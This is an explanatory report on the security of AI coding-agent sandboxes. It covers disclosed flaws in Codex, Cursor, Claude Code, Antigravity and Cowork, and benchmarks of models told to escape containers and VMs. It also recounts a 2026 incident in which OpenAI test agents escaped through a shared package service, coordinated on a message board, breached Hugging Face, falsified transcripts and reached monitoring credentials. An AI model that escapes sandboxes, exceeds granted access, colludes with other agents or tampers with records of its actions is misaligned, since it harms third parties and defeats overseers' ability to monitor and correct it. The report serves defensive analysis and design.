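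Fogel reported the flaw on 7 January 2026 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports. Its staff could not reproduce the attack at first because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, so the design has to limit the damage when it complies. OpenAI accepted the report, rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 and released a patch on 4 February. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, Codex now inspects the command's arguments and asks for approval unless the command is read-only.

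That repair works only if the checker interprets the arguments as the shell does. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), published in September, describes how Codex's checker interpreted certain PowerShell commands differently from PowerShell and classified them as safe. If a user opened an attacker's repository and Codex followed the instructions in it, Codex could again run a file-writing Git command without approval. The structured intents in Jing's design avoid this kind of disagreement because no shell has to interpret them.

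### A powerful service outside the sandbox

Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all used the stricter kind of Seatbelt profile, which blocks anything it doesn't explicitly allow. But many developers' Macs run Docker Desktop, whose background service creates containers and can share the user's files with them. Lisichkin (2026) found in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* that, with network access turned on, an agent in any of the three sandboxes could ask this service for a container with access to the user's home folder. The sandbox restricted the agent's own process but not what the service did for it.

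The vendors disagreed about whether this was a flaw:

- Cursor rated it high severity and shipped a fix.
- OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classified it as informational and declined to issue a CVE. It said its current permissions deny access to such services unless the user's profile explicitly allows it.
- The Gemini CLI team said its documentation already explained the risk.

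OpenAI's answer is reasonable if Codex requires separate permission to reach Docker. But Lisichkin's demonstration used only Codex's general switch for network access, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the permission system. The difference matters because a user who turns on network access to install a package probably expects to give the agent access to websites, not to every service on the computer.

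### Google's lower severity rating

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity ratings because it considered the flaws hard to exploit. An attacker would need to deceive the user directly or get the user to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch either flaw.

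Google's reasoning is more convincing for the macOS escape. That attack worked only if the user had turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and had let commands run without approval. Lisichkin objects that people often turn on a sandbox so that they can stop approving commands, and that those people were the most exposed.

The other flaw worked despite Secure Mode. The agent could write a task file that the editor would run the next time the user restarted it and reopened the project. Lisichkin (2026) notes in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 7* that the injected text could have the agent ask for a restart. The attack also requires the agent to work in a repository that contains a stranger's text, but coding agents routinely do so, so this condition does little to make an attack unlikely.

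In late February 2026, Google patched an earlier, comparable flaw found by Pillar, according to SecurityWeek. Antigravity's file search did not properly check one of its inputs and could run an attacker's commands despite Secure Mode.

Blocking the task file would be a small change, but Antigravity's developers had already blocked other sensitive files in the same folder and overlooked this one. Lisichkin argues that no list of permitted or forbidden files can solve the problem while the editor automatically runs settings that an agent wrote. To stop running those settings automatically, the editor would have to track who wrote each file.

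### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Other boundaries failed because the product did things in the wrong order. When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. The question protects them only if nothing in the folder can take effect before they answer.

Researchers at the security firm Check Point found that Claude Code's project settings could do so. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe three related flaws, all of which Anthropic has fixed:

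| Flaw | What the project's settings could do | When it happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | Run a command | After the user trusted the folder, but without separate approval | A clearer warning, August 2025 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | Approve and start the project's own MCP servers | Before the user could answer | No server starts before the user approves it, September 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Send Claude Code's requests, with the user's API key, to another server | Before the user could answer | No API requests before the user trusts the folder, December 2025 |

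The original trust prompt mentioned running files "with your permission", so the researchers expected another prompt before a hook ran. Users who accepted the original prompt had therefore agreed to less than Claude Code then did.

CVE-2025-59536 was worse because the repository could supply the user's consent. Claude Code had a setting that approved MCP servers in advance, which saved time for teams that shared a project, and it accepted this setting from the project itself. Rashidi lists the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10, compared with 7.5 for CVE-2026-21852. But the API key exposed by CVE-2026-21852 could give an attacker access to files that a whole team had stored in its shared workspace.

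Anthropic says that three of the reports it received between mid-2025 and January 2026 described ways to exploit code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. Each time, Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before reading or acting on the project's settings. It recommends that other developers treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from the same computer with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

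Codex had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-61260. TechNadu's *Codex CLI Flaw Allowed Silent Remote Code Execution Through Malicious Repository Configurations* explains that Codex automatically ran commands from a repository's settings, so anyone who could add to the repository could run code on the computer of any developer who used Codex there. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.23.0 by preventing projects from redirecting Codex to their own configuration.

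Even if a product waits for the user to trust a folder, the folder's contents can change afterward. A developer may trust a folder on Monday and download a colleague's changes on Tuesday, including a new hook. A product that relies on Monday's answer is applying it to a file that wasn't in the folder when the developer gave it.

### Checking one thing and using another

Security researchers use the term "time-of-check to time-of-use gap" when something changes after software checks it but before the software acts on it, or when the software acts on something it never checked. Rashidi describes CVE-2025-59536 this way because the project's code could run before the trust check took effect.

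Symbolic links, which point to files elsewhere, create a common form of this gap. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* describes a flaw that let sandboxed code create such a link. Claude Code's own process ran outside the sandbox, so when it later wrote to a path that looked safe but went through the link, it changed a file outside the workspace.

Another program could replace a link after the path check but before the write, so following links before checking the path, as Anthropic advises, is not quite enough. The safest design checks and changes the same open file, much as Sandlock checks and uses the same copy of a network address. An MCP server that handles files needs the same protection because it often runs outside the agent's sandbox, where its own path check may be the only one.

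The environment a command runs in can also change what the command does. Docker describes a Cursor flaw, reported by Pillar in August 2025, in which Cursor checked the command but an attacker could alter the environment it would run in. Cursor fixed the flaw in January 2026 by requiring approval for any command its checker could not classify. Docker, which sells a competing form of protection, says the fix blocked the demonstrated attacks but did not remove the underlying problem.

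Approvals can become outdated in the same way, as with the swapped files in Jing's tests, the updated kits in Docker Sandboxes and remote MCP servers that change after review. Rashidi argues that researchers should study timing flaws and MCP threats together, because in both cases software relies on a check after what was checked has changed.

### Agents that could change their own limits

CVE-2025-53773 affected GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's programming tool Visual Studio. The agent could change settings that governed its own approvals, even though the design relied on those settings to reflect the user's wishes. One successful injection could therefore remove the user from later decisions. Rashidi lists the flaw, which Microsoft fixed in version 17.14.12 of Visual Studio 2022, as a command injection with a severity of 7.8 out of 10.

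Codex had an even more direct version of this problem. Vulners' *CVE-2025-59532 Codex has sandbox bypass due to bug in path configuration logic* explains that versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could use a working folder chosen by the model as the sandbox's writable area, even if that folder was outside the one where the user had started the session. The operating system would then correctly enforce a limit that the model had set.

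Neither arrangement was a real security boundary, because the agent could change the limits. The user or the harness has to set them, and the agent must not have write access to where they are stored.

### Poisoned memory

A trust handoff can also happen between two sessions of the same agent, because an injection can survive in saved notes or in a file of standing instructions, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md. The next session may follow ordinary sentences in the file, so the file does not have to contain a program.

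Suppose an agent can only read web pages and save notes, and it saves a note containing an attacker's instruction. The note does no immediate harm, but if a later session loads it and also has access to the user's email, the instruction reaches an agent that can carry it out. Reviewing each session's access separately would miss this risk, and replacing the sandbox would not help if the new one loads the old notes.

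Anthropic presents memory poisoning as a growing threat but does not report having seen it in a particular attack. It expects products to need good classifiers that scan saved material when a session starts. These will miss some injections, as classifiers do elsewhere. Recording the source of each note, as Pirch and colleagues recommend, would help more, because the harness could keep treating anything from a web page as untrusted in later sessions, much as FIDES does within a session. But a note that combines a stranger's text with the user's wishes would also have to be untrusted, which would make the agent's memory less useful.

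### What contestants demonstrated at Pwn2Own

The Zero Day Initiative, a programme at the security company Trend Micro that pays researchers for vulnerabilities, held Pwn2Own Berlin on 14–16 May 2026. Entries in the new category for coding agents had to begin with something the contestant controlled, such as a web page, repository or media file, and exploit a vulnerability during a common use of the agent (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*).

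The rules excluded jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary and attacks that worked only in an unsafe mode or a mode without permission checks. They also excluded misleading displays, unless they involved permission prompts. The flaw in Antigravity's task files would probably have qualified, but the macOS escape might not have, because it required the user to let commands run without approval.

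The daily results by Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, give the following totals:

| Target | Attempts | Successful with a new vulnerability | Successful with a known vulnerability | Failed | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | $90,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $10,000 |

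Ten of the eleven attempts worked on stage. A vulnerability counted as known if the vendor had already heard of it or an earlier contestant had used it. A known flaw that still works is no safer for users than a new one. The numbers are not a ranking of the products, because there were few attempts and contestants chose their own targets.

They also do not show how many attacks used a trust handoff. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* withholds the details until the disclosure period ends, but traces the problems in all three coding agents to similar causes. The agents rely on common developer tools whose many features have become liabilities, and they ask users to accept risks they may not be able to judge. Pillar's Git findings fit the first cause, and Claude Code's original trust prompt fits the second.

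The Zero Day Initiative kept the same test for its next contest, Pwn2Own Ireland.

### Design rules

The cases support several rules for people who build coding agents:

- **Permit by list.** A sandbox or command checker should refuse whatever its authors did not consider. This includes local services such as Docker, which need their own permission, separate from internet access.
- **Treat settings that can start a program as code.** The agent should not be able to change them without an approval that shows the command. The rule has to cover settings in formats borrowed from other products.
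- **Confine the programs that read the agent's files.** If editor extensions and Git run under the agent's limits, a dangerous file that nobody listed does much less harm. This is harder to build, because those programs may need credentials or files that the agent should not have.
- **Keep the limits out of the agent's reach.** The model should not choose its own writable area, and a project should not be able to approve itself.
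- **Check the exact thing that will run, as late as possible.** If a file, link or server has changed since the user approved it, the approval should no longer count.

Cohen and colleagues also want products to record whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file. An editor could then refuse to automatically run settings the agent wrote while accepting those the developer wrote. Pillar's product records similar information, but the firm has not published data on how many attacks this stops.

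A coding agent writes code for a developer to run, and none of these rules can remove that handoff. If the developer runs the code on their own computer, it has their full access, even if the agent wrote it inside a microVM. Testing it in a sandbox first gives the developer a chance to find problems, but someone still has to decide when it is safe enough to run outside.

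## How well do sandboxes hold when a model is told to break out?

Most of the failures in coding agents did not involve breaking the sandbox itself. Researchers test a sandbox's strength by telling a model to break out and seeing whether it can. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) instead studies whether a model will leave during ordinary work, using routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes.

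There is little research on sandbox escapes. Rashidi found only six papers on escape and adversarial benchmarks by July 2026, and not all of them measure escapes.

### SandboxEscapeBench

The most systematic test is in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The test places a model in a container inside a virtual machine. The model succeeds if it submits a secret string stored in a file in the virtual machine, outside the container. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, so the test does not endanger the computers that run it.

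The researchers planted a known weakness in each of the 18 tasks. Four are in the orchestration layer, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight are in the runtime, which sets up and starts each container, and six are in the kernel. An expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, with levels 1 and 2 taking less than half an hour. The model gets a command line and is told to escape, but not which weakness the task contains. Nobody monitors it or tries to stop it. Each model made five attempts at each task.

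In the first results, Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in 49% of trials and GPT-5 in 50%. Both did well on levels 1 and 2, escaped in 40% of trials at level 3, and never escaped at levels 4 and 5. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, escaped in 18% of trials. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of them.

GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of trials, well below the older GPT-5's rate. Marchand and colleagues suspect that a change in training weakened its skills as an agent. Unwillingness may also have lowered the rate, since GPT-5.2 initially refused four of the 18 tasks and stopped trying early in 92.3% of its failed runs. A low escape rate can therefore mean that the model gave up, which is less reassuring than if the container had withstood a full attempt.

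These results were soon out of date. Marchand and colleagues tested four new models, and one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, solved every task at least once. Anthropic announced that model in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. The new tests allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million, which may explain part of the improvement, since success in the first tests rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

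| Model | Failed trials | Failed trials in which the sandbox crashed | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% |

The success rates assume that each model completed all 90 trials (18 tasks with five attempts each). Some attempts crashed because the model's own attack broke the container or the virtual machine, usually early on. Marchand and colleagues count these crashes as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and cut the agent off. But Mythos Preview never used its whole budget against a working sandbox without getting out.

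Mythos Preview also escaped a restricted sandbox in one of Anthropic's tests, after a researcher told it to try. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026), the model reached the internet with an exploit that Anthropic called "moderately sophisticated".

### What planted weaknesses show

A model with a perfect score on SandboxEscapeBench can find and exploit known weaknesses, but it may not be able to escape a patched and carefully configured container, which would have none of the benchmark's 18 weaknesses. Such a container could still have undiscovered flaws, which the benchmark does not test. Marchand and colleagues warn against treating their results as the chance of a break-in at a company with normal monitoring and defences.

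The easy tasks are still realistic because they use mistakes that developers make in practice, such as giving a container too many privileges or access to Docker's control service. While building the benchmark, the researchers themselves overlooked four unintended escape routes until models used them. One was default login details that still worked on the virtual machine. The researchers then closed all four routes.

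For some models, much of the difficulty was in finding the weakness. Telling Opus 4.5 which weakness a container had roughly doubled its success on hard tasks. The same hint made little difference to GPT-5 once it had enough tokens to explore. An attacker's ignorance of the system therefore gives defenders some protection, but they cannot rely on it.

Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

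### Trail of Bits' virtual machine

An August 2026 test examined whether that minimum is enough. The security firm Trail of Bits had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in cybersecurity, and told it to break out of the kind of virtual machine that one of its researchers normally used as a sandbox. The virtual machine ran on QEMU and the Linux kernel's virtualisation system, KVM. Nobody planted any weaknesses. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes three rounds, with newer software each time:

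| Software on the host | Flaws the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's existing installation of Debian 12, a version of Linux | A kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier | The host froze after about an hour |
| The newest kernel that Debian 12 offered | A disclosed flaw in a networking library, and a bug whose fix nobody had labelled as a security fix | Escape |
| QEMU and the networking library rebuilt from the latest source code, with only the necessary features | Three previously unknown flaws, and a kernel bug that Debian had not patched | Escape, in a run of about 12 hours |

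Trail of Bits counts all three attacks as escapes, although the first froze the machine before it could read the target file. The researcher had no doubt that the agent would have succeeded with more work. Marchand and colleagues would have scored the first attack as a failure.

The second round undermined the common assumption that stable releases get the security fixes they need. Debian 12 is an older, stable version that is supposed to receive security fixes without other changes. A fix reaches it only if someone recognises the bug as a security problem and adapts the fix for the older version. Nobody had recognised one of the two bugs as a security problem, and the fix for the other had not reached Debian 12. In the third round, no update could have removed all the flaws, because three of them were new. By the time Trail of Bits published its account, the kernel's developers had fixed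 both kernel flaws from that round, but the flaws in QEMU and the networking library remained open.

The test was limited to one machine and one model, without repeated trials. The researcher had also turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. This probably did not decide the outcome, since the agent tried to exploit those flaws and found the method too unreliable.

It matters more that the agent ran on the host and connected to the virtual machine from outside. The researcher chose this setup because they expected crashes. The agent could keep working when the virtual machine failed, and the researcher restarted the computer when the whole host froze. An agent confined to the virtual machine would normally lose its session in a crash. Starting outside also made it possible for the agent to cheat, though the researcher could inspect the final attack to check that it came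 from within the virtual machine.

Trail of Bits then tried a Firecracker microVM. The agent froze the machine again, using kernel flaws that its developers had already patched, but it did not escape. Trail of Bits calls Firecracker a substantially harder target but acknowledges that the agent might have succeeded with more time. Firecracker removes much of the software that the agent attacked in QEMU, but both depend on KVM, so a flaw in KVM can affect either.

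Smaller restrictions also stopped some attacks on the ordinary virtual machine. The agent found a usable flaw in the host's printing software, but AppArmor, a Linux access-control system, kept it from reaching the files it needed. It also found a flaw in QEMU's display code but could not exploit it because the researcher had turned the display off.

### Containers that held

The security firm Escape got a more encouraging result from containers. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by Escape research scientist Arnaud Fanthomme, describes 63 runs with four Claude models. Fanthomme put the models in eleven containers and asked them to read a file on the host. Nine of the containers had a configuration mistake. The other two had none that Escape knew of. One was hardened and used the standard runtime, runc, and the other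 added gVisor.

Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 escaped from the first eight misconfigured containers, and only Opus 5.5 escaped from the ninth. Haiku escaped from the five easiest, on which it needed less than four minutes and less than 30 cents. No model escaped from either hardened container.

This is good evidence that configuration matters, because the instructions were the same each time and only the container changed. It is weaker evidence about how much a hardened container can withstand. Opus 5 was tested in the hardened containers three times. If the other models were tested once each, there were 12 attempts in total across the two containers. Even if those attempts were independent, 12 failures would be consistent with a true escape rate as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence.

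The attempts were also short, with a budget of $2 each. The stronger models typically gave up on a container they could not solve after trying seven to 22 things. GPT-5.6-Cyber needed about 12 hours to find new flaws and combine them. The two results do not conflict, because Escape gave its models less time and Trail of Bits did not try its agent on a hardened container or gVisor.

*Container Escape Benchmark* is a longer test by Edera, which sells a product that gives each container its own kernel in a small virtual machine. It applies the 18 SandboxEscapeBench scenarios to that product. Edera tried 14 on a live system and judged the other four from the design. It reports that the product blocked 16 and reduced the effect of another. The remaining escape worked because the configuration shared the host's disk with the virtual machine.

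Edera also gave Claude Opus 4.6 administrator rights inside the virtual machine, documentation of the design and several days to find a way out, but the model failed. Edera has a commercial interest in this result, and Opus 4.6 was weaker than Mythos Preview on SandboxEscapeBench. But Edera at least gave the model enough time to look for unknown flaws, and the one scenario that worked points to a mistake that a stronger virtual machine would not fix.

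### The escape from Claude Cowork

On 23 July 2026, the firm Accomplish AI reported an escape from Claude Cowork that also involved a shared disk. Anthropic had designed Cowork's local virtual machine to have access only to the user's chosen folder and a settings folder. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that the researchers used a Linux kernel flaw to gain full control inside the virtual machine on a Mac. From there, they could reach the whole host through a writable connection to its file system.

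In the demonstration, the researchers connected a folder and sent Claude one short message. Claude then read and changed files all over the Mac without a permission prompt, and it could reach the user's login keys and cloud credentials. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people were running local Cowork sessions on Macs.

The attack got past the sandbox through the file sharing between the virtual machine and the Mac, without needing a flaw in the hypervisor. The design apparently relied on the kernel inside the virtual machine to keep Claude away from the rest of the shared disk, but the code that kernel was supposed to restrict could attack it. If the host had shared only the chosen folder, full control inside the virtual machine would not have exposed the other files by this route.

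Accounts of Anthropic's response differ. Victor Wynne's *There is a sandbox escape vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Cowork* quotes a report in The Hacker News that Anthropic classified the finding as informative and closed it without a fix, but the same report refers to users affected before a patch. Cowork's move to the cloud protects the user's computer from this attack, but TechRadar notes that people who still run it locally have to tighten their own settings.

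Anthropic had rejected a different report about Cowork in March. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes how the security firm Armadin ran commands with full rights inside Cowork's sandbox on Windows and removed its network limits. Anthropic replied that the attacker would already need to be running code on the host. The objection is reasonable because such an attacker could usually reach the user's files without Cowork, but it does not apply to Accomplish AI's demonstration, which began inside the virtual machine.

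### Better maintenance or more layers

Responses to Trail of Bits' result differ in emphasis. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) treats it mainly as a reason to patch quickly and use virtual machines that expose less software. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier writes "It won't work" and quotes Trail of Bits' conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain such an agent.

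Most of the results depended on whether the sandbox was properly configured and patched. Every intended escape route in SandboxEscapeBench relies on a planted mistake, and the models in Escape got out only where a container was misconfigured. In its first two rounds, GPT-5.6-Cyber used flaws that already had fixes. Its final attack also included one old bug, so a newer kernel would have stopped that attack, but the agent had found other flaws and might have built a different attack from them.

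Maintenance cannot remove flaws that nobody knows about, and AI is now helping people find them. Fanthomme describes a Linux flaw that went unnoticed for about nine years until the Chinese company Tencent found it with help from its own AI system. In one setup, the flaw let code in a virtual machine write into the host program running that machine. Configuration still mattered. On four of the five Linux versions Tencent tested, ordinary users could reach the flaw, but only because a device was left open to everyone.

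The evidence therefore supports relying on a well-maintained sandbox against a short or low-budget attempt, but not against the strongest models when they have many hours. A company that runs such models needs further layers of defense, each with different weaknesses. Two independent layers that each stopped 90% of attacks would let only 1% through, but if both depended on the same kernel, one flaw in it could defeat both.

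Different layers of protection can also stop different kinds of harm. Red Hat (2026) ran the same coding agent in a microVM, in an ordinary container with strict network rules, and with both the microVM and the network rules. The microVM contained kernel attacks but did not filter network traffic, while the network rules stopped data theft but not kernel attacks. Red Hat sells the platform it tested, but the result follows from what each protection controls.

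Trail of Bits recommends giving the agent few privileges, monitoring it, limiting how long it can run and starting each job in a clean environment. A time limit could have prevented the last escape in its own test, which took about half a day. Monitoring could also look for crashes, which accompanied many of the attacks. When a sandbox crashes, the harness could stop and alert someone, because restarting automatically gives the agent another attempt.

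## What happened when agents left their test environments without being told to?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without being told to do either. They got out through an internal service that supplied software packages. Every agent could reach this service, and the service could reach the internet, so it linked sandboxes that OpenAI intended to isolate from each other and from the internet.

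Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed that models under test had broken into real companies' systems. At Anthropic and Meta, a setup mistake had left the internet connection open, so the models did not have to break out of their test environments.

### The intended design

According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container, with network limits set separately from the container. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access, while others could read web pages through a controlled cache. Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Artifactory fetched packages from public registries and stored copies, so the containers never had to contact those registries directly.

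This is a common form of egress control, but three properties of the service undid the separation:

- **The agents shared it.** Many runs used the same copy of Artifactory and the same credential. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that Artifactory does not hide one user's activity from another, so agents could notice each other's package downloads.
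- **The agents could write to it.** One agent could leave a file or folder there for others to find.
- **It could reach the internet.** An agent that made the service fetch an arbitrary address did not need a connection of its own.

OpenAI had treated Artifactory as a source of packages, but it was also a confused deputy, a program that others can misuse to gain access they lack. Someone who checked each container's network rules separately could have missed this route because the connection to Artifactory was allowed.

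### Notes, warnings and a partial repair

Agents first wrote files to the service on 20 April. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach, so it left a note asking any other agent with the file to upload it. Other agents began finding and leaving notes the next day, and the notes grew into a message board. The agents did not need to exploit a vulnerability, because the shared credential already let them write to the service.

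By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. Around this time, an internal team noticed the board activity and some forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next stage of the incident in July did not know about the board or understand its significance.

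On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. ExploitGym is a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a given program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The next day, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. Even so, the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

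The agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it late on 4 July. Responders then found an unauthorised administrator account and took the service offline. They removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the functions the agents had exploited and started a rebuilt copy of the service. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI reported the administrator flaw to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

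That repair fixed the known flaw, but the new copy kept the setup that had made the flaw dangerous. It still served many agents, could reach the internet and let agents create folders without logging in. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

### From 8 to 21 July

- **8 July.** Agents set up a new message board, using the names of folders as messages.
- **9 July.** Two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine that held their sandbox. One tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through Artifactory. Agents also took over an unprotected application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal, and later used it as a base.
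- **10 July.** An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed online and posted them on the board.
- **11 July.** An agent made a Hugging Face server disclose production secrets. About eleven hours later, another agent ran its own commands there.
- **12 July.** Agents had administrator-level access in several groups of Hugging Face machines, less than 13 hours after first running code on one of them.
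- **13 July.** Agents downloaded private source code before Hugging Face shut them out. Others broke into OpenAI's copy of Artifactory again and forged administrator credentials.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- **19 July.** OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity linked to Artifactory, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.
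- **20 July.** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, which helped connect the two investigations.
- **21 July.** OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed that its models were responsible.

### The scale of the intrusion

OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints Hugging Face's summary of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected to the ExploitGym benchmark or a similar one, CyberGym.

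METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board, and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available but had fewer safeguards here.

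The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They had far too much material to read themselves, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, did most of the analysis. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out that the model deliberately deceived them. The broad numbers are more reliable than the accounts of what particular agents were trying to do.

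The message board greatly increased the damage because it made one agent's discovery available to hundreds of others. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A risk assessment that considered one agent at a time would have underestimated the blast radius, even if each sandbox had otherwise limited its agent perfectly.

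### The weaknesses involved

| Where | Class of weakness | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory | Fetching outside addresses on a user's behalf | Internet access |
| Artifactory | Faulty checks on access tokens and unsafe processing of package data | Administrator access |
| Hugging Face | Unsafe processing of uploaded datasets | Production secrets and control of servers |
| Other online services | Credentials already exposed on the internet | Places to store files and relay traffic |
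| OpenAI's machines | A publicly known Linux kernel flaw | A way out of a container on 19 July |

Several of these flaws were previously unknown. Willison (2026) reports that the release notes for one version of Artifactory listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

Hugging Face's own boundary failed in much the same way as the boundaries in the coding tools that ran commands from project settings. Its servers processed datasets from strangers, and parts of those datasets could run as code. The servers also held credentials that gave access to more of the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the routes into its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and improved its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes.

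Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

### Agents that reached their own monitoring

Many agents had already worked out the correct flag by reading public material about ExploitGym. They kept going because they inferred that an automated grader would also check how they had obtained it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about this grader, while OpenAI initially said the agents wanted the solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

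Because they were interested in the grader, some agents tampered with the record of their own actions. They replaced part of the software that ran tool calls, so that a transcript could show one command while a different one ran. METR found false entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to detect.

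OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately use, but METR says the agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. The two statements may refer to different records. A transcript is weak evidence if it depends on a component the agent can replace, so at least one record of commands and network traffic has to come from outside the agent's reach.

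On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's machines. An intruder with those sensor credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring meant to detect it.

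### What OpenAI repaired

| Repair | Earlier failure it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine | Agents used a kernel flaw to get from a container to its host | Flaws in the virtual machine, and any service it can reach |
| The sandbox and the surrounding cluster each restrict outbound traffic | Agents found indirect routes out and, on 19 July, opened new network entry points | Destinations that both layers allow |
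| OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment | Agents used it to communicate and reach the internet | Other services that sandboxes share |
| New tools will find and stop evaluations across the company | Runs continued after the June warning and for hours after the July alert | OpenAI was still developing these tools in August |

The virtual machine would not have contained the agents by itself. On 9 July, two agents already controlled the virtual machine around their sandbox, but the network controls still stopped one of them from connecting directly. That agent got out through Artifactory, which the controls allowed it to use. Removing Artifactory therefore addresses the original route more directly than strengthening the sandbox does.

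OpenAI still lets some high-risk runs use a service that provides cached web content. In May, agents used the web cache then in use to create repositories on Hugging Face and set up their own relays there. Any replacement needs the same scrutiny as Artifactory, including whether agents can write to it, whether they can see traces of each other, and whether it can send requests for them.

OpenAI also expanded its use of models that monitor an agent's written reasoning and actions. It says the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to detect the behaviour in this incident. In a simpler change that may matter as much, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that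 a severe alert is false. In June, the on-call staff had let the run continue.

### How much the production harness helped

The agents ran without several protections that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI had to turn off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work because they would have interfered with the test. But the agents also lacked the production system prompt, which encourages Codex to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions.

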